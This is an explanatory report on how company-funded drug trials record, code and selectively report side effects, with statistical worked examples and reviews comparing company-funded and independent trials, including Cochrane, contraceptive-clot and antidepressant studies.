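# Company-run drug trials and the selective reporting of side effects

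## How a company tests its own drug and how side effects are recorded

The company that hopes to sell a new drug usually designs and pays for the trials, holds the data and analyses it. Regulators and doctors rely on the results to judge whether the drug is safe. Because the company gains when its drug looks good, researchers have long asked whether its control over the trials changes what it reports, especially about side effects. Sponsorship bias is a tendency for results or conclusions to favour the product of whoever funded the study. Selective reporting means publishing some trials, outcomes or events and not others, depending on what they show. Companies that build AI models also run safety tests on their own products, so the much longer record of drug trials may be relevant to them too.

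### Who runs a trial and who sees the results

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to the drug or to an alternative, such as an older drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing up such trials, gives three reasons for doing this. Random assignment stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards one treatment, so the groups tend to match even on traits nobody measured. It lets statisticians work out how often luck alone would produce a given difference between the groups. It can also help with blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Blinding matters for side effects because a doctor who knows a patient is on the new drug may be quicker, or slower, to blame it for a symptom.

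The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the international standard for drug trials, defines the sponsor as the company, institution or person responsible for starting the trial, managing it and arranging the money. The sponsor is also responsible for the protocol, the trial's written plan, and for judging the drug's safety during the trial. Doctors at hospitals and clinics treat the participants and send their records to the sponsor.

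An ethics committee has to approve the protocol and the consent forms before anyone joins, and it reviews the trial at intervals afterwards. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the trial doctor should vote. But according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, the committee generally gets only blinded data while the trial runs. If 18 participants have heart attacks, the committee can learn the total but not that 12 of them were taking the drug.

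A data and safety monitoring board, a small group of clinicians and at least one statistician, is often the only body that sees results by treatment group before the trial ends. The sponsor sets up the board and usually helps choose its members, who should have no other financial tie to the company. The board can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor decides. US rules require a board only for certain emergency research done without consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness.

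During the trial, the sponsor must quickly report to the regulator any reaction that is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, and must send periodic safety updates. When the company applies to sell the drug, it submits its full reports. Regulators can also inspect sites and files, but under the EMA standard they should not routinely ask for the sponsor's internal audit reports, to help auditors stay independent.

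### One side effect, from complaint to journal article

Suppose a woman in a year-long trial of a migraine pill starts to lie awake at night. Whether the researchers learn of it depends first on how the trial collects reports of side effects, which its protocol specifies. In some trials, staff ask every participant a fixed list of questions at each visit, while in others they wait for participants to report problems themselves. If she blames stress and nobody asks about her sleep, the problem goes unrecorded.

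If a participant mentions a medical problem, the trial doctor enters a short phrase on her case report form, the record kept for each participant. The problem is recorded as an adverse event, which means any unwanted medical occurrence during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. Even a wrist broken on an icy pavement counts. An adverse event is serious if it kills, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay, leaves lasting disability, or is a birth defect. Other important medical events generally count as serious too. An event can be serious without being severe. Mild dizziness qualifies if it leads to a hospital admission, while a blinding headache that passes at home may not.

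The doctor must immediately report nearly all serious adverse events to the sponsor, with an opinion on whether the drug caused them. The protocol specifies which other events to report and when. The doctor's opinion on the cause can be wrong. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by FDA staff, gives the example of a participant with a history of pancreatitis caused by alcohol. If the pancreatitis returns during the trial, the doctor may well blame alcohol when the drug was the cause.

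Next, a coder working for the sponsor matches the doctor's phrase to a term in a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA. The dictionary has five levels and more than 77,000 terms, according to *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials*, which describes a project to pool statin trials. Some of the merging is useful. For example, notes about a sore left hip, a sore right hip and a hip that hurts on walking all become "Pain in hip". But the dictionary also splits symptoms that belong together. As Proestel and colleagues point out, one doctor may write "insomnia" and another "trouble falling asleep", and the two patients are then recorded under different terms. Lethargy, listlessness and fatigue fall into three separate chapters, for nervous, psychiatric and general disorders.

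Coders also disagree about which term fits an event. The systematic review *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* found only one study that compared two coders on the same events. The coders chose different terms for 12% of the events, and experts judged 8% of the coding medically inaccurate. A wrong code matters more for some events than for others. In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, researchers who reanalyzed the data concluded that the original coding had put suicidal events under milder labels.

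The coded events go into the sponsor's database. Under the EMA standard, the sponsor should change a doctor's entry only if it can justify the change, has the doctor's agreement beforehand and documents it. The sponsor also should not have sole control of the data. A company that followed these rules would find it hard to delete an event without leaving a trace. It has more discretion in the analysis, where its statisticians decide which participants to include, how long after the last pill to keep counting events, and which coded terms to combine. They are supposed to set in advance the criteria for including participants, and to report any later departures from the plan.

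The sponsor uses the database to produce the clinical study report, a long internal account of the trial written for regulators. The woman appears in it as one count in a table. If the table groups people by exact term, she may be one of a handful with "Initial insomnia", several rows away from the people with "Insomnia".

The sponsor then submits its reports to the regulator. In the US, it also submits the underlying data files, which lets reviewers recombine side effects that were split across several terms. Proestel and colleagues describe 104 groupings that FDA staff built to do this, and a check of them on 459 trials. The check used drugs whose labels already listed the side effect in question, and 93% of the stricter groupings showed a higher rate on the drug than in the control group, as expected. It did not establish whether the groupings catch more than single terms would. Regrouping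 also cannot recover events that the doctor never recorded.

The last step is the journal article, which is the only account of the trial that most doctors see. It may have room for only one table and a paragraph on harms, and its authors, who often include company staff, choose what to report. A table limited to events that at least 5% of participants had could omit the woman's sleeplessness just because the coder had split it. Readers often have little information with which to check these choices. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials published in four leading journals in 2015 and 2016, which found that 28% gave no details of how the researchers had collected data on harms and 89% did not report who had decided whether the drug was responsible.

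In *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* (2016), Zarin and Tse, both then at the US public trial registry, describe the whole path of trial data as a series of transformations. Some follow rules set in advance, and others probably rest on judgements made along the way. How much an outsider can check therefore depends on where on that path they start. They can redo the arithmetic from the coded data, but they need the original forms to check whether the codes were right.

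### Ratios, intervals and who gets counted

Suppose 1,000 people in the migraine trial take the pill and the other 1,000 take a placebo. Over the year, 12 people on the pill and 6 on placebo have a heart attack, so the risks are 1.2% and 0.6%. The risk ratio is the first risk divided by the second. Here it is 2, which means the risk was twice as high on the pill. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

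A hazard ratio is similar but compares the rates at which events occur over time, which helps when some people are followed for longer than others. Suppose the doctors lose contact with 400 people on the pill halfway through the year. They have then followed the pill group for about 800 person-years and the placebo group for 1,000. Twelve events in 800 person-years is a rate of 1.5 per hundred person-years, and six in 1,000 is a rate of 0.6. If those rates hold steady through the year, the hazard ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.6, or 2.5.

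Both figures are estimates from a small number of events, so researchers report each with a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For 12 heart attacks against 6, with everyone followed for the full year, the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.75 to 5.3. This interval includes 1, so by convention the difference is not "statistically significant".

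The count of 12 depends on the choice of analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including events after they stop taking the drug. An on-treatment analysis counts only events that occur while a participant is taking the drug or within a short window afterwards, say 14 days. If a man stops taking the pill in March because of chest tightness and has a heart attack in May, only the intention-to-treat analysis includes it. If five of the 12 heart attacks on the pill and one of the six on placebo happened after the window closed, the on-treatment comparison is 7 against 5, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.4.

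The better method depends on how and when the drug does harm. If it does harm only while it is in the body, intention-to-treat adds months of irrelevant follow-up and pulls the ratio towards 1. If the harm builds up slowly, or early symptoms make people stop taking the drug, the on-treatment count can miss it. An analyst who chooses the method after seeing the results can therefore choose whichever one gives the preferred result.

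### Why harms are harder to establish than benefits

Planners choose a trial's size so that it can detect a benefit. They generally name one primary outcome in advance and calculate how many people they need to have a good chance of seeing the effect they hope for. In one trial of the cancer drug avelumab, described by Hopewell and colleagues, planners expected the drug to cut the rate of death or worsening disease by 42%, so they needed 132 patients, 66 in each group. Planners make no such calculation for harms. There may be hundreds of kinds of harm, most of them uncommon and many that nobody thought to name beforehand.

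The number of people in a trial limits which side effects it can rule out. If a side effect has a true risk *p*, the chance that none of *n* people gets it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If none of 300 people on a drug has liver failure, the true risk could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases among a million users. For a group of 66, as in the avelumab trial, a side effect that never appeared could still affect about one patient in 22.

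Even when events do appear, someone has to distinguish those the drug caused from those that would have happened anyway. A few reactions are so distinctive that a single case points to a drug. FDA's examples are agranulocytosis, a collapse in white blood cells, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. But heart attacks in older people happen with or without the drug, so only a comparison of rates between groups can show an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 0.6% to 1.2%, a trial needs roughly 3,900 people in each group. The invented migraine trial has 1,000 in each and would miss such a doubling about seven times in ten.

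A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a drug is safe. The sponsor of the migraine pill could truthfully write that heart attacks did not differ significantly between the groups. But the data are compatible with the pill preventing a quarter of heart attacks or multiplying them by five, and the best single estimate is that it doubles them. An independent academic with the same data would face the same uncertainty, but might have less reason to emphasize the lack of a significant difference.

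Splitting a side effect across several terms makes it even harder to detect. Suppose 60 people on the pill and 30 on placebo have trouble sleeping, a risk ratio of 2 with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.1. If the coder spreads these cases evenly over three terms, each row of the table shows 20 against 10. The ratio in each row is still 2, but the interval now runs from 0.94 to 4.2, so a reader going down the table finds nothing significant.

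Chance can also make a harmless drug look harmful: researchers who test for 100 unrelated kinds of event should expect about five to look significant by chance. A company that calls an unexpected finding a fluke may be right, and often nobody can tell from one trial. Hopewell and colleagues accept that single trials usually lack the size and follow-up to estimate harms well. They propose combining many trials, which works only if each trial has reported its harms adequately.

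### Why companies run the trials anyway

The sponsor makes or influences most decisions in this process, and its income depends on the trial's results. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved behaves well.

There are still reasons for companies to test their own drugs. Large trials can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, many of the drugs fail, and taxpayers would otherwise pay to test products whose profits go to someone else. The company knows the compound, the doses and the animal results better than any outsider, and has staff whose job is running trials. The law also puts the burden of proof on the company. Since 1938, US manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. A company that misleads the regulator or hides a danger risks prosecution, lawsuits from patients and the loss of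 the product. How much this deters companies depends on how likely outsiders are to find out, and for most trials the sponsor holds the most complete records.

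## Company-funded trials compared with independently funded trials

If companies' control over trials affects the results, the trials they pay for should favour their drugs more often than trials paid for by governments, charities or universities. Researchers have compared the two many times since the mid-1990s and have found fairly consistently that company-funded trials report more benefit and reach more favourable conclusions. Far fewer studies have compared side effects, and their findings conflict.

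### How a funding comparison works

In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the philosopher Sismondo (2021) describes how researchers usually compare company-funded and independently funded trials. They pick a disease or drug class, collect the published trials and sort them by funder, which most articles declare. They then record whether each trial's results favoured the drug under test, which usually means a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome. They separately record whether the authors' conclusions favoured it. The conclusions can differ from the results, since authors sometimes recommend a drug that showed no significant benefit.

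Suppose 80 of 100 company-funded asthma trials have favourable results, compared with 60 of 100 independently funded ones. The risk ratio is 80% divided by 60%, or 1.33. This is the same calculation as for heart attacks in the migraine trial, except that it counts trials instead of patients. A reviewer can pool these ratios from many fields, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This keeps the comparison reasonably fair, because each ratio compares trials within a single field.

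Sorting trials by funder is hard because a company may support a trial in several ways. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, notes that this support may include free drugs, statistical analysis or medical writers. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2023) counted a trial as independent if the company donated the drug but had no part in designing, running or analysing the trial. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) counted a trial as company-funded if its authors named a maker of one of the drugs as a sponsor. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* (Van Lent, Overbeke and Out, 2013) argues that such studies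 are hard to compare or combine without standard definitions. Putting trials in the wrong group usually makes the groups look more alike, so it is more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

### The Cochrane review

The largest pooled comparison comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, included 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, which according to Sismondo cover more than 8,000 trials. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), had found only 30. The main ratios were:

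| What the papers counted | Company-funded relative to independent | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |

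If 60% of independent trials had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 76% of company-funded ones did. Using the ratio for conclusions, 60% of independent trials would correspond to about 80% of company-funded ones. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. Another 19 papers compared the size of the benefit, but their reporting and results varied too much for the reviewers to pool them.

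The ratio of 0.83 means that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies. If they matched in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of company-funded ones. A mismatched conclusion could be more or less favourable than the results, but company-funded studies also had more favourable conclusions, so most of the extra mismatches presumably made the product look better than the results did.

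Lundh and colleagues also compared the two groups of trials on the standard checks for bias. They found no difference in how researchers generated the random sequence, whether anyone could foresee the next patient's assignment, how many participants were lost to follow-up, or whether outcomes were reported selectively. The company-funded trials did better on blinding. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks could not explain the more favourable results of company-funded trials.

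The checks assess whether researchers carried out the trial properly, but a well-conducted trial can still be a poor test of a drug. A company could randomise and blind a trial perfectly but compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival, or stop after 12 weeks when a side effect takes a year to develop. Sismondo lists the choice of comparator, dose, participants and duration among the ways a sponsor can make a favourable result more likely.

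### What the harms figure supports

The estimate for harms is far less certain than the others. If 30% of independent studies had favourable results on harms, the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 means that anywhere from 19% to 88% of company-funded studies could have them. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of this evidence as very low, the lowest of Cochrane's four grades.

The review does not establish whether companies make their products look safer than independent researchers do. Its best single estimate for harms, 1.37, is larger than the one for efficacy, but the data are compatible with no difference, with a much bigger bias on harms than on efficacy, and with company-funded studies reporting harms less favourably than others. The review describes the harms results of the two groups as "similar", which readers could easily take to mean that funding makes no difference to reported harms.

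An earlier version of the same review, which Seehusen and Koren (2013) summarised for family doctors in *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, had seemed much more definite. It pooled three papers covering 561 studies and gave a ratio for harms of 1.87, with an interval from 1.54 to 2.27. Company-funded studies appeared to report favourable results on harms nearly twice as often. The 2017 update pooled four papers. Its estimate was lower, and its interval was about four times as wide on the logarithmic scale standard for ratios. More data normally narrow an interval. This one most likely widened because the papers' results conflict and the pooling method allows for it, although a change in method or in which papers qualified could also have contributed.

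The 2017 review's searches ended in 2015. Cochrane's website still carried that version in August 2026, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still relies on the review's figure for conclusions. The best pooled estimate for harms therefore comes from four papers that are all more than ten years old.

### Studies aimed at side effects

Golder and Loke (2008), in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, asked whether funding affects the reported numbers of side effects or only what authors write about them. They searched ten databases and got 4,069 hits, but only six studies qualified.

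The six surveys did not agree on the numbers. One survey of 370 trials on many topics found that company-funded trials reported adverse effects more completely than others. This is plausible, since companies have to record these events for regulators, while a university team may have neither the staff nor the obligation to do so. A survey of 504 studies of inhaled steroids found no clear difference after adjusting for other factors. But for two products, manufacturer-funded studies found a lower risk of harm than other studies did. Those two findings are weaker evidence because they came from subgroup analyses that were not planned in advance.

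Four of the six studies indicated that authors with company funding were more likely to conclude that a drug was safe, even when their own study had found a significant increase in side effects. Golder and Loke concluded that funding "may not be a major threat" to the raw figures, but they were concerned about how authors interpreted them. These figures came from published articles, so the comparison cannot detect adverse events that the articles left out.

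*Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (Nieto and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 504 studies of inhaled corticosteroids, the standard preventive drugs for asthma. Of the 275 studies funded by a drug's manufacturer, 34.5% found a statistically significant difference in adverse effects, compared with 65.1% of the 229 studies with no drug-company money. The company-funded studies therefore found a significant difference about half as often (ratio 0.53, interval 0.44 to 0.64).

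Nieto and colleagues then adjusted for design, in effect comparing company-funded studies with independent ones that had used similar doses and methods. One feature they adjusted for was the use of parallel groups, in which each participant stays on one treatment. In the main alternative, a crossover design, each participant takes both treatments in turn, which makes small effects easier to see. After the adjustment, the ratio rose to 0.94, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.15, and most of the gap between company-funded and independent studies disappeared.

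The interpretation of these results depends on why the companies chose those designs. They may have tested lower doses because doctors prescribe lower doses, while academics used high ones to find out what the drugs can do to the body. In that case the adjusted ratio is the fairer one, and funding had little effect on the numbers. But companies may also have chosen lower doses because they expected high ones to cause more side effects. Funding would then have influenced the results through the design, and adjusting for design would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Nieto and colleagues suggested that funding may affect how researchers design studies.

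Design does not so easily explain their other finding. Among studies that found a significant increase in side effects, authors with company funding called the drug "safe" 3.68 times as often as authors without it, with an interval from 2.14 to 6.33. That is not necessarily wrong, because an increase can be statistically significant and still too small to matter to patients. But authors without company funding could have made the same judgment, and they seldom did. The company-funded studies may have found milder increases on average, but that would have to explain a nearly fourfold difference.

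*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen and colleagues, 2003), a broader study of drug trials, also suggests that the difference lies in how authors interpret results. The odds that a trial's authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high in company-funded trials as in trials funded by non-profit organisations, with an interval from 2.0 to 14.4. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. If 20% of non-profit trials recommended the drug, an odds ratio of 5.3 would mean that 57% of company-funded trials did, which is nearly three times the share. Neither the size of the drug's benefit nor its adverse events seemed to explain the gap.

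### Blood clots and the contraceptive pill

Studies with different funders reported noticeably different risks of one serious side effect, blood clots in the veins. In the mid-1990s, several studies suggested that newer "third generation" contraceptive pills caused more of these clots than second generation pills. *Third generation oral contraceptives and risk of venous thrombosis* (Kemmeren, Algra and Grobbee, 2001) pooled the evidence. The pooled studies were observational, with the pill chosen by women and their doctors, so they are more open to distortion than randomised trials.

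The overall odds ratio was 1.7. Because clots are rare, this is practically the same as a risk ratio, so women on the newer pills had about 70% more clots. The odds ratio was 1.3 (interval 1.0 to 1.7) in the four studies that drug companies had financed directly and 2.3 (1.7 to 3.2) in the other five. The second estimate is about 1.8 times the first (interval roughly 1.2 to 2.7), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

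The risk to any one woman was small. Kemmeren and colleagues estimated that the newer pills caused about 1.5 extra clots for every 10,000 women taking them for a year. Assuming the same underlying rate, the estimate would be about 0.6 extra clots based on the company-funded studies and about 2.8 based on the others. Across millions of users, that is a large difference in the number of women harmed.

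Thorogood, a public health researcher, suggested in a published response in *Third generation oral contraceptives and risk of venous thrombosis* that study quality might explain part of the gap. Thorogood said that company grants rarely go through the rigorous peer review that most large independent funders require. Kemmeren and colleagues agreed that quality might matter and added publication bias as another possibility. Their article had already mentioned a Dutch press report that a company had kept secret some results confirming the higher risk.

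The newer pills turned out to carry a higher risk. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study of clots and deaths due to the pill, describes a series of studies since 1995 that found this higher risk. The combined estimate from the company-funded studies was also above 1, but it made the risk look much smaller. This is some of the clearest evidence that company funding can be associated with a lower estimate of a real harm, but it covers nine observational studies of one type of drug.

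### More recent comparisons

Most recent work is still about benefits. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 of the most cited clinical trials. Companies had funded at least part of 409 of them, and 364 of those (89%) reached conclusions favouring the sponsor's product. The share was 92% for trials that companies had funded alone and 80% for trials they had funded jointly with others. The paper gives no comparable figure for independently funded trials, because it recorded only whether a trial favoured a company-sponsored treatment. Heavily cited trials are also an unusual sample, since trials of successful drugs tend to attract more citations than trials of drugs that fail.

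In the same study, 59% of the 600 trials had at least one author who worked for a company. Company statisticians took part in the analysis of 47% of the trials and did all of it for 21%. The 303 trials with only company funding were more likely than the other 297 to have a publicly available full protocol (92% against 72%). But outsiders could already obtain the data for only one of the 303, compared with 15 of the 297.

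*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies* (2024) compared 82 company-sponsored trials of antibody drugs by whether the funder owned the data and the right to publish. Results favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder did and in 63% of those where it did not. This gap is consistent with funder control affecting results, but with so few trials it could be due to chance.

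Gazendam and colleagues studied 157 trials of biologics (drugs made from living organisms or their products) published in three leading journals from 2018 to 2020. Among the trials whose primary outcome they assessed, 85% of the company-funded ones had a significant positive result, compared with 67% of the rest. The ratio of these two rates is 1.27, the same as in the Cochrane review. The researchers excluded trials designed to test safety from this analysis, so the result doesn't apply to harms.

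Other studies have found no difference. Bührer and colleagues analysed 164 trials of heart and circulation drugs from five major journals. They compared the size of the reported benefit within groups of similar drugs, using outcomes such as heart attack, stroke and death. Company-funded trials showed practically the same benefit as others (ratio 1.01, interval 0.93 to 1.09). The main weakness is that only 12% of the trials, about 20, had no company funding (a table in the same paper implies 32), and these were spread over many drugs. The interval is narrow, however, and if it is right, any effect of funding on these outcomes is small. Deaths also leave less room for favourable interpretation than pain scores do.

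Results seem to vary by field. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) compared the odds of a favourable primary outcome on the new treatment with the odds in the control group. In cancer, this odds ratio was 1.89 in company-funded trials and 1.13 in non-profit ones. The gap was much smaller in cardiovascular disease, at 1.83 and 1.56, which is reasonably consistent with the result from Bührer and colleagues. In trials of devices and procedures, the funding source made no difference.

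A 2026 study of hand surgery trials, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, also reported no significant difference. The primary outcome was positive in 46.9% of company-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.26, almost the same as the Cochrane ratio for efficacy. The study was probably too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance, so it provides little evidence against such a difference.

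Some new drugs have too few independent trials for any comparison. In 2025 Cochrane published three reviews of GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite and have become widely used for weight loss. The World Health Organization had commissioned the reviews to inform its guidelines. *Is tirzepatide an effective weight-loss treatment for adults living with obesity* (Franco, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the drug's maker had helped fund, design, run and report all nine studies in the review. *Is semaglutide an effective weight-loss treatment for adults living with obesity* (Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues, 2025) found that the maker was involved in 17 of 18 studies. *Liraglutide for adults living with obesity* (Meza, Bracchiglione and colleagues, 2025) found that the manufacturer had funded 22 studies. Cochrane's *GLP-1 drugs effective for weight loss, but more independent studies needed*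 puts the total number of studies in that review at 24.

These company-run trials did report side effects. Nausea and digestive problems were more common on the drugs in all three reviews, and Meza and colleagues concluded that liraglutide may also increase serious adverse events. Franco and colleagues found that tirzepatide may make little or no difference to serious adverse events. Bracchiglione and colleagues called semaglutide's effect on them unclear over the first two years, and thought that side effects probably lead more people to stop treatment in the longer term. All three teams asked for independent studies, without which nobody can say whether other researchers would have found the same rates.

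### Why company trials might look better without any distortion

Company-funded and independently funded trials differ in ways other than their funding, so the gap in efficacy results is not necessarily due to bias. Sismondo, who helped write the 2012 version of the Cochrane review, overlooks these differences when he argues that it must be. He reasons that there is no reason for independent funding to shift results in any consistent direction, so company funding must be doing so.

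Companies may test better drugs than independent funders do. Gazendam and colleagues point out that companies pay for trials only of the products they think are most likely to succeed. If 80% of the drugs in company-funded trials work, compared with 63% of those in independent trials, and every trial correctly reports whether its drug works, then company-funded trials will report success 1.27 times as often as independent ones. Looking at trials in which rival companies compare the same two drugs avoids this problem, because the drugs are the same whoever pays.

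For harms, the choice of drugs could matter just as much. A company that sees liver damage in early tests will often abandon the compound, so the compounds that reach large trials should be safer than average. Independent researchers sometimes begin a study because they suspect a drug of causing harm. Both practices would make company-funded trials look better on safety even if companies concealed nothing. But if companies record side effects more thoroughly, as the survey of 370 trials suggests, their trials should report more of them. This might offset selective reporting and produce a ratio near 1.

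Differences in trial size also complicate the comparison. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a company-funded trial in phase 3, the stage of large trials that usually comes before approval. The average for trials supported by Britain's public health research funder was about £1.3 million. Cheaper trials tend to have fewer participants, and a small trial seldom finds a significant increase in a rare side effect. A researcher who counts "no significant increase" as favourable will therefore treat small trials as evidence of safety even when they had too few participants to test it properly.

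The two groups of trials may also differ in what they compare the drug with. In the study by Gazendam and colleagues, 79 of 116 company-funded trials (68%) compared the drug with a placebo or with nothing, against 17 of 35 independent trials (49%). (The abstract gives 78% for the company-funded trials, which does not match the paper's counts.) Beating a placebo is easier than beating another effective drug. When Gazendam and colleagues compared only trials with the same kind of comparator, the gap between funders shrank and was no longer significant, but the groups were very small. A company might choose a placebo to get a better result, or because a regulator wants to know whether the drug works at all.

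Independent researchers can be biased too, because they have theories to defend and a striking result can help their careers. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol. The independent experiments found a benefit of about 2.0 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 in those with some company money. One suggested explanation is that companies gain from realistic or even pessimistic results at this stage, because these help them avoid paying for expensive human trials that fail. The stated conclusions still favoured the statin in 18 of 19 experiments with company money, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. Only three of the experiments were funded entirely by companies, so the comparison is weak evidence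 about research of that kind.

Finally, these ratios measure only the difference between the groups. If company and university authors each left half of all serious adverse events out of their articles, the published numbers would show no difference. Researchers can detect such omissions only by checking the articles against fuller records of the same trials.

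## The same drugs tested by rival companies

Trials of the same drugs paid for by different funders can show whether company-funded trials get more favorable results only because companies test better drugs. Suppose two companies sell rival sleeping pills, and each pays for trials comparing the two. The better pill should win most of these trials, whoever pays. If each company's trials usually favor its own pill, the quality of the pills cannot be the reason. The companies probably differ in how they run trials or in which results they publish.

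### Antipsychotics that each beat the others

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues examined trials that compared second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia, with each other. They found 42 reports, 33 of them sponsored by companies. They hid the drug names and doses in the 30 abstracts they could use and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. In 27, it was the sponsor's drug. If the sponsor's drug were as likely to lose as to win, the chance of 27 or more wins would be about four in a million. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid.

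The doctors' six-point scale had no neutral score, so they had to decide which drug an abstract favoured even if it called the two about equal. Some of the 27 wins may therefore reflect slight differences in wording.

Heres and colleagues also read the full reports for anything that could have helped the sponsor. They found questionable doses, unclear entry criteria and apparently selective reporting of side effects. Some reports lacked information on very likely side effects, such as weight gain with olanzapine. The abstract of one trial comparing quetiapine with risperidone detailed a difference in movement problems that favoured the sponsor's drug. It also mentioned the side effects that counted against the drug, but not whether those differences were significant. The reviewers considered most of these problems subtle and did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead. They also said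 that only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could show whether the flaw had changed the result.

Some of the same researchers later pooled the blinded trials in *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht et al., 2009). They found that the differences in efficacy held up fairly well when they accounted for company sponsorship. The contradictions may therefore have come more from the trial authors' conclusions than from the patients' scores.

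### Oostrom's comparison of 509 trials

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, by the economist Oostrom (2024), makes the same kind of comparison using actual trial results. The main analysis covers 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker funded the trial, employed one of its authors, or had declared financial ties to one of them.

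Wyeth sold the antidepressant venlafaxine (Effexor) and was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's fluoxetine (Prozac). Venlafaxine did better in 12 of the 14, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Trials comparing the antidepressant paroxetine with placebo show how the calculation works. Patients counted as responding if their depression score fell by at least half. In trials where paroxetine's maker was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials where the maker was not involved, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between these advantages, 14 points.

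Oostrom combined all the pairs in one statistical model, which in simplified form is

*y* = *βS* + *G* + controls + error

*y* is how far a drug beat the placebo or the least effective drug in its trial, and *S* is 1 if the drug's maker sponsored the trial and 0 if not. *G* is a separate constant for each drug in each pair, so the model compares trials of venlafaxine against fluoxetine only with other trials of the same two drugs. The model also controls for the publication period and the type of rating scale. *β* is the sponsorship effect.

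The estimate of *β* was 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. Sponsorship was therefore associated with an increase equal to about half the average advantage of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial; the average likelihood was 39%.

The effect fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave large trials more weight. For antipsychotics alone, which Heres and colleagues studied, it was 0.09 and could have been zero, so most of the evidence comes from antidepressants.

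### How much unpublished trials explain

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to companies selectively publishing trials in which their drugs did well. The data included 77 unpublished trials that earlier reviewers had gathered from regulators, companies and registries. A trial was more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, while the results for other drugs made little difference.

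Adding the 77 trials to the analysis reduced the sponsorship effect by about 20%, but many more trials probably remain hidden. The data contained results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Oostrom therefore counted each unpublished trial four times, which reduced the effect by about 50%. Under the more extreme assumption that the whole collection contained only a quarter of all trials, Oostrom counted each unpublished trial 19 times, and the reduction was about 90%.

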